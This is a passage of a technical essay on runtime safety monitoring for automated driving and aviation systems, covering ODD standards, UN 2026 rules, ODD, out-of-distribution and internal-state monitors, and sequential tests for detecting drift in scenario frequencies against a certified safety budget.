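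It is unclear whether the standard covers monitoring. According to the scope of the published edition, it "does not cover the monitoring requirements of the ODD attributes". But Clause 7.2, titled "Monitoring ODD attributes", requires the automated driving system or a dispatcher to "be able to compare the defined ODD with the COD". The COD, or current operational domain, is the set of conditions in the vehicle's immediate vicinity at that moment. The most natural reading is that the standard requires the ability to make this comparison but leaves open how, how accurately and how often to make it.

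For example, a system might be allowed 70 km/h on dry roads and 40 km/h in rain, so the vehicle or the dispatcher has to recognise rain and reduce the limit. The clause also recommends anticipating when the vehicle will leave the ODD, early enough for the system to hand over to a user, switch to a reduced mode or bring the vehicle to a minimal risk condition, such as a safe stop.

All of this concerns one vehicle at one moment. The closest ISO 34503 comes to a frequency is a time limit, which a vehicle can check with a clock. For example, an ODD can include heavy rain for up to two minutes. Developers may add their own attributes, so one could try to write "dark signals on at most 1.1% of trips" into the ODD. But the required comparison could not test that limit, because calculating a share of trips requires the fleet's records.

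### The United Nations rules of 2026

International rules for automated driving now include monitoring after approval. S&P Global's *UN forum adopts global safety framework for automated driving systems* (2026) reported that a forum of the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe adopted the framework in June 2026. It consists of Global Technical Regulation No. 26 and UN Regulation No. 185. On 30 July 2026, the United Nations (2026) sent notice of Regulation No. 185 to the parties to a 1958 agreement on vehicle approvals. The regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them object by then.

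Both texts rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service than on fixed tests with pass marks, as a co-chair of the responsible working group told the forum in March (session report reproduced in *ADS: Draft guidance and interpretation document*, GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). Manufacturers must monitor performance continuously and report on it (UN News, 2026). They must also investigate safety-relevant occurrences, report them to the authorities and use the findings to refine the hazards they have identified, according to the law firm Sidley's analysis of the draft technical regulation, *A new global milestone for autonomous vehicles* (2026). The draft guidance contains reporting templates, with thresholds that define a critical occurrence.

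Occurrence reports would eventually reveal a rising safety cost, but like published crash counts, they don't show whether a scenario has become more common or more dangerous. To tell which, an authority would also need the number of uneventful trips in each class. The remedy depends on which it is, since an operator could respond to more frequent power cuts by suspending service in the affected districts, but a controller that performs worse at the same junctions needs technical work.

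Details of the monitoring are still under discussion. In October 2026, the European Commission presented a paper on SPIs to the working group. The researchers tested indicators on a driving dataset with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The distance to the vehicle ahead ranked a random crash as more dangerous than a random stretch of normal driving with probability 0.883, and the time to collision did so with probability 0.832, where chance would give 0.5. Such indicators react earlier than crash counts. Their average over a fleet would also change if the mix of scenarios became more dangerous, but, like crash counts, it would not show whether the scenarios or the driving had become worse.

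A paper from Japan for the same meeting discusses end-to-end systems, in which a single AI model performs the whole driving task, from perception to decisions. It predicts problems with reproducing the model's behaviour and finding the root cause of an accident. Yet Ratiu and colleagues require the root cause to be found after every SPI violation. If the cause inside the model cannot be found, records of how often each scenario occurred become more valuable, because they can still show whether the mix of scenarios has drifted.

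The United States is also preparing voluntary guidance. Its road safety agency, NHTSA, has opened a consultation that runs until 31 July 2027. Possible topics include data monitoring, reporting and continuous safety monitoring of fleets.

### A certified failure bound for a runtime monitor

Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, propose a certificate that includes frequencies from the start. They criticise the EU AI Act and similar frameworks for requiring evidence of safety without putting a number on acceptable risk. An authority first sets an acceptable failure probability δ and a domain ε of input variations that the system must tolerate. The developer then tests the neural network from the outside, adding random disturbances within ε to many sampled images and estimating for each image how often they lead to a wrong classification. The average of these estimates, plus a margin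 for sampling error, is an upper bound on the failure rate. The system passes if this bound is no higher than δ.

The worked example is the camera of an automatic emergency brake. Levy and Perl divide its domain into glare, a scratched lens and sensor noise, and require

Σ ω_i P(failure | ε_i) ≤ δ,

where the exposure weight ω_i is the estimated frequency of condition i in service. Apart from the symbols, this is the certified claim J(p) ≤ d. One difference is that the conditions can overlap. Sensor noise is always present and has a weight of 1, so the weights add up to more than 1 and do not form a profile of separate classes.

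After release, an onboard monitor uses the certified bound as its baseline. If the surroundings leave the domain ε, for instance in extreme weather that the certificate doesn't cover, the monitor can trigger a manoeuvre that brings the vehicle to a minimal risk condition. The monitor doesn't use the exposure weights. Suppose the certified sum exactly equals δ, half of it from scratched lenses, and scratches then become three times as common as the fleet ages. The sum rises to 2δ, but the monitor doesn't react because the certificate covers scratches of this kind.

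Levy and Perl acknowledge that the certified rate stops being valid as soon as the real environment differs materially from the tested one, and they require recertification when the operational domain changes. However, their scheme has no measurement that would reveal a change in the weights. The operator could supply one with a frequency monitor, which counts how often each condition occurs and recalculates the sum.

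The proposed arithmetic is a more serious obstacle. The example adopts a limit from aviation, δ = 10⁻⁹ per operating hour, and calculates the number of samples from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average is likely to lie from the true value. Even if no disturbance caused an error, a 99% bound of 10⁻⁹ would take ln(100)/(2 × 10⁻¹⁸), or about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ images. At a million images a second, the test would last more than 70,000 years. Under the simpler rule for t tests without a failure, which gives a bound of 4.6/t, the same bound would take 4.6 billion independent tests. The example also compares a failure probability per disturbed image with a limit per hour without converting one into the other, and it contains no measured failure rates. The weighted sum is useful because it shows a regulator where the assumed frequencies enter the calculation.

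Aviation has yet to settle how to certify such systems. Levy and Perl mention that a working group of EUROCAE, an aviation standards organisation, is developing a way to certify neural networks in aircraft, together with the European aviation regulator EASA.

### Who has to watch what

| Text | Who watches | What they watch | Where frequencies come in |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 21448 | Developer | Incidents and other SOTIF issues in the field | Acceptance criteria and validation targets |
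| UL 4600 | Developer | Metrics with thresholds, tied to claims | Any SPI that concerns a frequency |
| ISO 34503 | Vehicle or dispatcher | Current conditions against the ODD | Nowhere, apart from time limits |
| UN rules of 2026 | Manufacturer, who reports to authorities | Performance and safety-relevant occurrences | Rates of occurrences |
| Levy and Perl's proposal | Monitor on board | Current conditions against the certified domain | Exposure weights, at certification |

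None of the duties in the table explicitly requires comparing the observed scenario mix with the certified profile. UL 4600 gives an assessor the best grounds for requiring this comparison. Everything related to safety belongs in the safety case, so a developer who calculated the expected cost from a profile has to include that profile among the claims. If no SPI tests the profile, the assessor can object that a change in the mix would leave the budget claim unsupported without anyone noticing.

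## How can a system recognise a situation outside the conditions it was designed for?

ISO 34503 requires the vehicle or a dispatcher to be able to compare current conditions with the ODD, but does not specify a method. The simplest is to write the ODD as rules about measurable quantities and have a program check them continuously. Other monitors learn the boundary from simulations or recorded data, or examine the inputs and internal values of a neural network. All of them assess the present situation on its own, so a single flooded street is enough to raise an alarm. This makes them suitable for monitoring the term p_new c_new, which accounts for situations outside the certified classes.

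### From an ODD model to a running monitor

In *From Operational Design Domain to Runtime Monitoring of AI-based Aviation Systems*, Torens, Gupta and colleagues turned a written ODD into a working monitor. Their main example is a drone that stands in for an air taxi. As it approaches a landing pad, a neural network searches onboard camera images for people. The network was trained on images taken at altitudes of 20 to 50 m, speeds of up to 10 m/s, and pitch and roll angles of at most 10 degrees, and these ranges became its ODD. Above 50 m, people would look smaller than in any training image.

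The engineers first draw the ODD as a tree in a modelling tool. Its main branches, adapted from ISO 34503, are the environment, static objects such as buildings, and moving objects such as the drone itself. Each leaf holds a quantity and its limits, for instance an altitude of 20 to 50 m, with warnings below 25 m and above 45 m. The tool exports the tree as a text file, and a translator converts it to RTLola, a language for rules about streams of data. The translator declares each quantity as an input and writes a "trigger" for each limit, a condition that makes the monitor report a violation.

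A person still has to connect the model to the drone's data by matching the names, converting the units and adding the height of the airfield. The model uses altitude above ground in metres, whereas the flight software logs "alt" in millimetres above sea level. The paper's triggers imply that the airfield is 180 m above sea level, so the limits of 20 and 50 m become 200 and 230 m. A drone at 210 m above sea level logs 210,000, so without the unit conversion the monitor would report a violation at every reading. A slightly wrong airfield height would be harder to notice, because the monitor would run normally with the wrong limits.

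Torens and colleagues ran the rules on logs from the drone's test flights, and the monitor found a violation of the altitude limits. They also simulated an airliner with an ODD of 10,000 to 15,000 feet, using a script to set the autopilot's targets outside that range. Both checks used recorded data, but the same rules can run on board because a compiler can translate RTLola into C++ or Rust.

Such a monitor helps more when its limits match the conditions in which the network works well. *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components* (Torens, Jünger and colleagues, 2025) tested this in twelve drone flights, all but the first over mannequins. Six flights were planned to break at least one limit, for instance by flying at 80 m or tilting the camera by 45 degrees. In a random sample of 587 images from all flights, 74% of the network's detections were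 correct, and it found 51% of the mannequins. In the images from inside the operational design domain (ODD), 96% of detections were correct and the network found 87% of the mannequins. Ignoring its output outside the ODD would therefore have improved its results considerably. However, an ODD monitor cannot help with the 13% of mannequins that the network missed inside the ODD.

### A catalogue of known traffic situations

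Separate limits for each quantity are less suitable for traffic, where the danger often depends on the vehicles' positions relative to one another. In *Towards Runtime Detection of Novel Traffic Situations*, Saxena, Grundt and colleagues instead use a catalogue of formulas. Each formula describes a set of situations by the positions, distances and other attributes of the vehicles. A situation is novel if it satisfies none of the formulas.

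In their example, a car collects data on a two-lane highway. The catalogue is empty at first, so every situation is novel and the car records everything. After the first day, experts look through the recordings and add three situations:

- The car is in the left lane.
- The car is in the right lane, with no other car in sensor range.
- Another vehicle is in the left lane, at least 50 m behind the car.

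From then on, the car records only while none of the three formulas is true. The second formula is true when the list of nearby cars is empty and the car's sideways position is between the edges of the right lane. (The paper mistakenly prints the edges of the left lane.) Saxena and colleagues ran the monitor in CARLA, a driving simulator, first with the empty catalogue and then with the three entries. They did not measure how often it missed a situation that an expert would call new.

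The purpose was to save storage, because a modern vehicle's sensors produce about 5 GB of data per second. The same verdict could serve as a safety alarm, and an engineer could trace every alarm to the formulas that failed. But the result depends on how the experts word the entries. An entry that required only a car in the left lane would also cover a left lane with a pile-up ahead. The formulas also describe single moments, not sequences, so a vehicle ahead that repeatedly brakes and accelerates may match a known entry at every moment. Saxena and colleagues leave sequences to future work.

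A match with the catalogue also assigns the situation to a class, which a fleet needs to count how often each class occurs. But a situation can satisfy several formulas at once, so a count would need a rule for choosing between them.

### Predicting that the system is about to leave its ODD

Rules and catalogues require experts to know where the boundary lies. They may not know this if the controller is a black box, which engineers can test but not inspect. Torfah and Seshia (2022), in *Runtime Monitors for Operational Design Domains of Black-Box ML-Models*, therefore learn the boundary from the system's behaviour. They define the operational design domain (ODD) as the conditions under which using the learned component does not endanger the system, whereas in the standards the developer specifies the ODD. Under their definition, retraining the controller can move the boundary even if no one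 has changed a specification.

Torfah and Seshia's monitor predicts from a sequence of observations whether the system is about to leave its operational design domain (ODD), the conditions it was designed for. They train the monitor by counterexample-guided refinement, in which they find cases it gets wrong and retrain it with those cases included. In conformance testing, they compare its predictions with the system's behaviour. They evaluated the framework on an autonomous driving case study.

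Cluitmans (2025), in *Learning Predictive Monitors for Autonomous Vehicles Using Binary Decision Trees*, applied a variation of the framework to a car that must avoid a parked car, in three simulated scenarios of increasing complexity. A program labels each short sequence of observations by whether a collision follows a fixed number of steps later, then fits a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions about the observations. This tree then monitors new simulations, and each missed collision or false alarm becomes a counterexample for the next tree.

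The car brakes when the monitor raises an alarm, so nobody can tell whether a collision would have happened without it. Cluitmans therefore measured the share of runs with an alarm, the share with a collision, and the rate of late alarms. The collision rate includes runs in which the monitor raised the alarm in time by its definition, but the car could not stop before the impact. Neither main rate is enough by itself, because a monitor that always raises an alarm would prevent every collision but never let the car complete a trip.

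In the simple scenarios, the trees achieved a very low collision rate with a stable alarm rate. In the more complex ones, they overfitted the training runs, so they raised far more alarms than there were collisions. Cluitmans concludes that complex scenarios need another type of classifier. However, a more powerful classifier would still use the same observations, which may not contain enough information to distinguish a near miss from a collision.

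A monitor can handle this uncertainty by estimating a probability instead of giving a yes or no. *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* (Skurka, Junges and colleagues, 2026) uses hidden Markov models, which describe a system as moving between states with certain probabilities while sensors provide only noisy observations. In one benchmark, an autonomous plane approaches a runway that ground vehicles cross. The monitor doesn't receive the vehicles' true positions, so it uses the observations so far to calculate how likely each possible state is, and from that the risk of a collision within a set number of steps.

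Skurka and colleagues estimate the probabilities from simulated runs, but some states occur so rarely that there is little data about what happens next. They therefore learn an interval for each probability, and their monitor reports the highest risk compatible with the intervals. For example, if a vehicle drove onto the runway in one out of ten similar situations, a single estimate would be 10%, while the interval might extend to 40%. With an alarm threshold of 30%, only the monitor that uses the interval would raise an alarm. The method also calculates the lowest compatible risk and runs more simulations around the observation sequences for which the two risks are far apart.

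On a benchmark with two robots and 1,001 states, monitors with ordinary Markov models underestimated the risk for almost half of the observation sequences, while those with intervals almost always overestimated it. The two monitors that Skurka and colleagues trained directly on observations, without a model of the states, were less accurate. The approach did not scale well. For an airport model with 10,760 states, the estimates were far from correct, and learning a model with 21,520 states did not finish within 12 hours.

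The intervals allow for scarce data, but not for a change in the surroundings. If ground vehicles cross the runway more often than they did in the simulation, the true probability may move outside its interval, and the reported risk may then be too low.

### Deriving the boundary from recorded data

Many systems have neither a complete specification nor a simulator that covers their surroundings. According to the doctoral thesis *Operational Design Domain Monitoring and Augmentation for Autonomous Driving*, existing research does not directly express the ODD in quantitative terms. Recorded operation can help. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, place a bell-shaped bump around every recorded state. At the recorded state itself, the bump has a height of 1, and it falls towards 0 with distance. If α_i(x)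 is the height of bump i at a new state x, the combined affinity is

α(x) = 1 − Π (1 − α_i(x)),

where the product runs over all recorded states. Three bumps with a height of 0.5 at x give an affinity of 1 − 0.5³, or 0.875. A state belongs to the ODD if its affinity reaches a threshold.

The method sets the threshold using permitted states that it kept out of the construction. With a "false-exclusion budget" of 10%, a further state from the same source has at most a 10% chance of falling below the threshold. If the developer also has examples of forbidden states, the method narrows the nearby bumps until the affinity at each example is low enough.

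Christensen and colleagues tested this method on two parts of an aircraft collision-avoidance system, with 622,110 recorded states for the vertical part and 385,925 for the horizontal part. More than 99% of the test states that the method accepted were inside the known ODD. But it accepted only 59% of the test states inside the ODD for the vertical part and 46% for the horizontal part, because the recordings did not cover large areas of the permitted range. Many of the test states came from across that range, so these figures do not predict the false-alarm rate in normal flight.

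A simpler method draws the smallest convex shape around all recorded states, but that shape includes any gaps between them. In a test with a forbidden region in the vertical part, the convex shape wrongly accepted 55% of the states in that region. The bumps accepted 4%, which fell to 0.6% once the method had examples from the region.

The region shows where there are data, but operation inside it is not necessarily safe because it includes any unsafe states in the recordings, as Christensen and colleagues point out. The method also keeps only one of any group of records that match to within the sensors' resolution, so a state that occurred a thousand times influences the bumps no more than one that occurred once. The region therefore contains no operational profile.

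The threshold depends on how often each condition appears in the records used to set it, because those records keep their original proportions. The 10% limit on false exclusions therefore holds only while new situations come from the same mix of conditions. If a fleet starts to operate more often in permitted conditions with few recordings, the monitor may reject more than 10% of permitted situations.

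### From training images to an alarm threshold

A camera image has too many pixel values for anyone to specify a range for each. An OOD detector reduces the image to a few numbers and measures how unusual they are compared with the training data. The drone in the flight tests of Torens, Jünger and colleagues used four properties, each on a scale from 0 to 1:

- Brightness: the average grey value.
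- Saturation: the average strength of the colours.
- Entropy: a measure of how varied the grey values are, which is low when there is little contrast.
- Edges: the share of pixels where the grey value changes sharply.

The simplest detector treats each property separately. Engineers calculate the property for every training image, fit a smooth curve to the values and set cutoffs that exclude the rarest ones, for example the lowest 1% and the highest 1%. At runtime, the detector flags an image if any of its properties falls outside the cutoffs. With four properties and these example cutoffs, up to 8% of ordinary images would trigger a false alarm.

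Separate cuts also miss unusual combinations of ordinary values. The Mahalanobis distance, which the drone's developers use for several properties at once, takes correlations into account. Suppose that brightness and edges have a correlation of 0.8 in the training images, because sunlight both brightens a scene and sharpens its shadows. Write u and v for the number of standard deviations by which a new image differs from the average in brightness and in edges. The squared distance is then

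M² = (u² − 1.6uv + v²) / 0.36.

An image that is 1.5 standard deviations above average in both brightness and edges has M² = 2.5. An image that is 1.5 above average in brightness but 1.5 below in edges has M² = 22.5, although neither value is unusual on its own. Such an image might show glare through a dirty lens. If the training values follow a bell curve, 1% of them have an M² above 9.2. A threshold at that value accepts the first image and flags the second.

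The drone's network processes up to 15 images a second, so a false-alarm rate of 1% per image would produce an average of up to nine false alarms a minute. These would probably come in clusters because successive images are alike. A higher threshold would reduce the number of alarms but let more unusual images through.

For the last flight, the researchers blurred the camera's view with three layers of transparent tape. The edge value was at most 0.01 with the tape and at least 0.1 without it, so any threshold in between would have separated the blurred images from the clear ones. Brightness, saturation and entropy were similar with and without the tape, so a detector that used only those three would have missed the blur. Designers therefore have to anticipate which kinds of unfamiliarity matter.

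### Monitoring the network's internal state and outputs

An unusual image is a problem only if it leads to a wrong output. In *Learning Run-time Safety Monitors for Machine Learning Components*, Vardal, Hawkins and colleagues (2024) consider monitoring particularly difficult because nobody supplies the correct answer during operation. Any monitor therefore has to infer errors from indirect signs.

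Cheng (2023) lists four sources of signs that a neural network is outside the conditions it was designed for. Engineers can compare the network with a redundant system, check its output against physical laws, check whether successive outputs are consistent, or monitor how the network reaches its decision. The first three also work for conventional software, while the last is specific to neural networks.

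A system can raise an alarm when the network's confidence score falls below a threshold. This score is the easiest internal sign to use, but networks are often very confident when they are wrong. Another method is to run several networks and treat disagreement between them as a sign of uncertainty.

A "box" monitor checks the values in one of the network's layers. Engineers run the network on the training images, record the layer's values for each correct detection, and group detections with similar values. For each group, they store the smallest and largest value at every position in the layer. These ranges define a many-dimensional box. If a new detection's values lie outside all the boxes, the monitor rejects the detection.

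Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2023), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, argue that such monitors should be judged by how well they discard the network's wrong outputs. Many researchers have instead tested how well monitors separate familiar from unfamiliar data, which is called out-of-distribution (OOD) detection. In the paper's experiments on popular datasets, good OOD detection results could give a false impression of safety and did not show which monitor caught errors best.

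### Three monitors on one landing task

Dario, Chenevier and colleagues compared all three kinds of monitor in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), using a network that locates the runway in images from a landing aircraft. They trained the network on 6,410 synthetic images of 22 runways and tested it on 2,212 synthetic images of 79 others. They counted an image as an error if the network missed the runway or marked something else. They used a strict test for a match, requiring the network's rectangle and the true one to share at least 70% of the area they cover together.

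The ODD monitor runs first and checks whether the aircraft's position and attitude lie within a specified approach cone. The OOD monitor runs next, using the same four image properties as the drone, with a separate cutoff for each. The last is a box monitor, which checks the network's response to the remaining images. Dario and colleagues class it as an out-of-model-scope (OMS) monitor because it is meant to detect inputs that the model can't handle.

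Three metrics describe the outcome, each as a share of all images. The safety gain is the share that the network gets wrong and the monitor rejects. The residual hazard is the share that the network gets wrong and the monitor accepts. The availability cost is the share that the network gets right and the monitor rejects. The last column of the table follows from the other three.

| Monitors | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Error rate among accepted images |
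|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20.2% | 0% | 20.2% |
| ODD | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% | 19.6% |
| OOD | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% | 19.9% |
| OMS | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% | 18.1% |
| ODD + OOD | 7.4% | 12.7% | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| ODD + OMS | 7.4% | 12.7% | 20.3% | 17.6% |
| OOD + OMS | 7.1% | 13.1% | 20.2% | 18.0% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% | 17.7% |

Together, the monitors reject 48% of the errors. Each adds something to the other two, so Dario and colleagues call the three kinds complementary. They also find the availability too low for safety-critical use, because the monitors needlessly reject 31% of all images.

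The last column is even less encouraging. The three monitors together reject 41% of all images and remove 48% of the errors. Rejecting 41% of the images at random would remove about 41% of the errors, so the monitors do only slightly better. The error rate among accepted images falls only from 20.2% to 17.7%. Individually, the ODD and OOD monitors are barely better than random rejection. The OMS monitor is clearly better, as its rejections contain nearly twice as many errors as a random selection of the same size would.

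An ODD monitor can reduce errors only if leaving the ODD makes them more likely. The monitor does poorly here because the network is almost as accurate outside the approach cone (78% of images correct) as inside it (80%). In the drone flights, by contrast, the excursions were large and the network did much worse outside the ODD.

### Unusual but harmless, familiar but dangerous

Dario and colleagues also distorted the test images in five ways, each at three levels of severity. Some of the results were:

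| Test images | Errors without a monitor | Images the OOD monitor rejects | Images the OMS monitor rejects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undistorted | 20% | 19% | 11% |
| Medium fog | 26% | 79% | 14% |
| Medium frosted blur | 39% | 19% | 17% |
| Medium defocus blur | 42% | 100% | 21% |
| Strong noise | 82% | 100% | 13% |

Medium fog makes the images look very different from the training data, but the network still handles most of them correctly. The OOD monitor rejects 79% of them, though the network would have been correct on about three quarters of the rejected images. Frosted blur, by contrast, nearly doubles the error rate, but the four properties stay within their usual ranges so often that the OOD monitor rejects no more images than it does without the blur.

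For defocus blur and noise, the OOD monitor removes every error by rejecting every image. Dario and colleagues accept this because these distortions are rare in practice. That is reasonable for a landing if the pilot can take over, but it relies on an assumption about how often the distortions occur. In a region with frequent fog, the same monitor would make the system unavailable much of the time.

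The OMS monitor rejects only 13% of the images with strong noise, although the network gets 82% of them wrong. Errors are even less common among the images it rejects than among the noisy images as a whole. This is probably because the monitor examines the values behind each detection, so it has nothing to check when noise prevents the network from detecting anything. An alarm for images without any detection might help in this test, where every image contains a runway, but not in a search for people on a landing pad that is usually empty.

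Unfamiliarity is therefore an imperfect substitute for danger. Some newer detectors instead score an input by its effect on the cost of the task.

### Conditions that the sensors do not measure

The written ODD for the landing task sets four conditions: a runway with distinctive markings, a position inside the approach cone, an unobstructed view, and clear daylight without fog or rain. The ODD monitor checks only the cone, because the dataset contains no information about the weather. A foggy image violates the ODD without triggering the ODD monitor, so in the test the OOD monitor had to detect the fog indirectly from the four image properties.

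Torens, Gupta and colleagues describe this problem for rule-based monitors in general. An engineer can easily write "cobblestone" into an ODD, but a sensor may be unable to distinguish it from concrete. Engineers can translate some concepts into measurements, for example by defining light rain by drop size and rainfall rate. Other concepts require outside information, such as data from a weather service. If no sensor or service can determine a condition, or if the sensor fails, the system cannot establish that it is inside its ODD. Torens and colleagues conclude that it then cannot use the learned component safely. If applied strictly, this rule would often make the system unavailable because a measurement was missing rather than because conditions were dangerous.

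Learned monitors have the same difficulty, though it is less obvious. Skurka and colleagues withheld some of the system's variables in several of their benchmarks. In one, based on the board game snakes and ladders, even the cautious monitor with intervals underestimated the risk for some sequences. Their proof that the monitor converges to the best possible one assumes the model has the right set of states. If an important variable is missing, more data will not necessarily correct the estimate.

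### Drift among familiar situations

Suppose the share of the hypothetical robotaxi fleet's trips that pass through dark signals rises from 0.5% to 2%, which puts the fleet over its safety budget. An ODD monitor, an OOD detector and a box monitor would not raise an alarm, even if all three worked as intended, because dark signals are within the ODD and appear in the training data.

A monitor that assesses each trip separately cannot detect a change in the mix of trips, whatever score it uses, because it gives the same result for a trip however common such trips are. If q_k is the share of trips in class k and a_k is the share of those trips that trigger an alarm, the fleet's overall alarm rate is Σ q_k a_k. This rate changes with the mix if some classes trigger more alarms than others. For example, the monitors might raise an alarm on 0.5% of clear-road trips, 4% of rain trips, 10% of trips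 through road works and 15% of trips through dark signals. The change in the mix would then raise the overall rate from 1.0% to 1.2%. The individual alarms would look the same as before, so only a test on a stream of trips would reveal the increase. Reducing false alarms in the known classes would weaken this sign, because each a_k would move closer to zero.

The European aviation regulator, EASA, includes the "range and distribution" of the operating parameters in its definition of an ODD, which Torens, Jünger and colleagues quote from its 2024 concept paper. This definition goes further than the one in ISO 21448, which contains no frequencies. In another objective, EASA asks applicants to design systems that can monitor their inputs for both range and distribution.

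The drone's OOD detector compares each image separately with the training distribution, so it does not test whether the images as a group still follow that distribution. If every image on a flight were brighter than 90% of the training images but below the detector's cutoff for the top 1%, the detector would accept them all. Ten independent images from the training distribution would all fall in that range less than once in ten billion times.

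## How can a change in scenario frequencies be detected?

A frequency monitor compares the observed shares of the scenario classes with the certified profile, in four steps:

1. Assign each episode to a scenario class.
2. Count the episodes in each class over a window, such as the last 1,000 trips.
3. Compare the counts with those the certified profile predicts.
4. Raise an alarm if the difference exceeds a threshold.

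Because the monitor examines many trips together, it can find drift among situations that are individually familiar.

### Counting the trips

A trip that passes through both heavy rain and dark signals could be counted in whichever of the two classes has the higher cost. Whatever rule the developer chooses, the certified shares and class costs must be calculated with the same rule, or the counts will differ from the profile even when there is no drift.

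*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) counts occurrences of each scenario per hour of driving, so one trip can contribute to several scenarios. In its example, a car meets a partially blocked lane 0.02 times an hour, and the probability of injury in each encounter, estimated by simulation, is 5.6 × 10⁻⁵. Multiplying the two gives about 1.1 injuries per million hours, roughly ten times the example's total budget.

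Missing trips can distort the counts too. *Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data* (Lindon and Malek, 2020) discusses online experiments in which faulty data processing removes some participants but not others. A robotaxi operator could make the same mistake by discarding cancelled trips. If cars get stuck at dark signals and passengers cancel, the recorded share of dark-signal trips may fall during a power cut.

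The certified profile is an estimate, so *Uncertainty-Aware Measurement of Scenario Suite Representativeness for Autonomous Systems* (2025) expresses the match between a test suite and expected operation as an interval. If the robotaxi fleet's 0.5% for dark signals came from ten trips out of 2,000, the true share could be between about 0.24% and 0.92%, and a later measurement of 0.8% might not reflect a change.

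### Differences that matter for the budget

The standard way to compare counts with a profile is the chi-square test. With n_k trips in class k out of N, its statistic is

X² = Σ (n_k − N p_k)² / (N p_k).

The cost of a class does not appear in this formula. A cost-weighted statistic uses the observed shares q̂_k = n_k/N and the certified class costs:

T = Σ (q̂_k − p_k) c_k.

T estimates how much the change in the mix has added to the expected cost, so one can compare it directly with the headroom, which is 0.0006 in the robotaxi example. Here are both statistics for three possible windows of 1,000 trips:

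| Clear road / heavy rain / road works / dark signals | X² | T |
|---|---|---|
| 900 / 80 / 15 / 5 (as certified) | 0 | 0 |
| 860 / 120 / 15 / 5 | 21.8 | 0.00016 |
| 893 / 80 / 15 / 12 | 9.9 | 0.00069 |

If nothing has changed, X² exceeds 16.3 about once in a thousand windows. With that threshold, the chi-square test raises an alarm for the additional rain, which uses up about a quarter of the headroom, but not for the additional dark signals, which put the fleet over budget. T correctly ranks the additional dark signals as the more serious shift.

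In *From Tea Leaves to System Maps* (Leest, Raibulet and colleagues, 2025), engineers who run learned models also complain that tests comparing two datasets raise too many alarms, and that many of the shifts these tests find are harmless. The engineers' own rules are often improvised, such as an alert when the share of premium accounts changes by more than 10%.

T also has random error. In the example, its standard error is about 0.0084/√N. For a window of 1,000 trips that is 0.00027, and about one window in fifty exceeds the headroom by chance. With 10,000 trips the standard error falls to 0.00008, and a window almost never exceeds the headroom by chance.

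### What goes wrong when a test is repeated

The false-alarm level of an ordinary test applies to a single use. An operator who tests each day's trips at the 1% level should expect three or four false alarms a year, and has a 97% chance of at least one.

Pooling all the data since release and retesting the total each day still causes too many false alarms. The daily results are no longer independent, but each test is another opportunity for a false alarm. Lindon and Malek point out that such a test will eventually reject even a true hypothesis if someone keeps collecting data until it does. In their simulations without any real change, a chi-square test at the 5% level, repeated as data arrived, produced 654 false alarms. A sequential test, designed for continuous use, produced 37.

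### Accumulating evidence trip by trip

The simplest sequential test is a likelihood-ratio test. The operator chooses an alternative profile q in advance and multiplies one factor per trip:

L_n = Π q_k(i) / p_k(i),

where k(i) is the class of trip i and the product runs over the first n trips. Suppose the alternative is that dark signals have risen from 0.5% to 2%, and the monitor distinguishes only trips with and without them. Each dark-signal trip multiplies L by 0.02/0.005 = 4, and every other trip multiplies it by 0.98/0.995, or about 0.985.

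L is like the wealth of a gambler who starts with 1 and bets that dark signals have become more common. If the certified profile still holds, the average factor is 0.005 × 4 + 0.995 × 0.985 ≈ 1, so the gambler has no reason to expect a profit. A large L is therefore evidence against the profile.

L is an example of an e-process. Cao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates*, define this as a quantity that never becomes negative and whose expected value under the tested hypothesis is at most 1, whatever rule decides when to stop. For processes built from fair or unfavourable bets, such as L, Ville's inequality then gives

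P(L_n ever reaches 1/α) ≤ α.

An operator who raises an alarm when L reaches 1,000 has at most a 0.1% chance of ever raising a false alarm, even if they check L after every trip for years.

The expected delay follows from the average growth of ln L. If dark signals really make up 2% of trips, it grows per trip by

0.02 × ln 4 + 0.98 × ln(0.98/0.995) = 0.0128.

This quantity is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two profiles. The test needs about 540 trips to reach ln 1,000 = 6.9. Typically, eleven of those trips will pass through dark signals, compared with the three expected under the certified profile. The actual average is slightly higher because the last jump usually carries L past 1,000, and the delay varies widely, with a standard deviation of about 350 trips. At 10,000 trips a day, 540 trips take less than an hour and a half. In that time the fleet would have, on average,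 0.8 additional hazardous events compared with the certified rate.

The delay is longer if the alternative is wrong. For example, the test aimed at 2% needs about 4,200 trips to detect a rise to only 1.2%, which is just over budget. L tends to shrink when the share is below 1.08%. By coincidence, this is almost the share at which the headroom runs out, 1.1%, so the test does not respond to most harmless increases.

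Lindon and Malek avoid choosing one alternative by averaging over all possible profiles. In effect, their factor for a trip in class k is the share predicted for that class from earlier trips, divided by p_k. The predictions start from an initial guess and rely more on the counts as trips accumulate. In one simulated example with three classes, the certified shares were 10%, 40% and 50%, and the true shares were 10%, 30% and 60%. The test rejected the certified shares at the 5% level after 144 observations. It also gives a range of plausible shares that is valid at all times, which an engineer can use to calculate the highest and lowest plausible values of Σ q_k c_k.

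Lindon and Malek prove that their test will eventually detect any departure from the profile, however small. This is a drawback for a certificate because every city differs at least slightly from its certified profile and will eventually trigger an alarm.

A test of the budget itself avoids this. Cao and colleagues monitor a different kind of certificate, a function of the system's state that should not rise on average during a run. They multiply factors of the form 1 + λδ, where δ is the latest rise and λ is the size of the bet. The same construction works for a budget if each trip in class k contributes the factor

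1 + λ(c_k − d).

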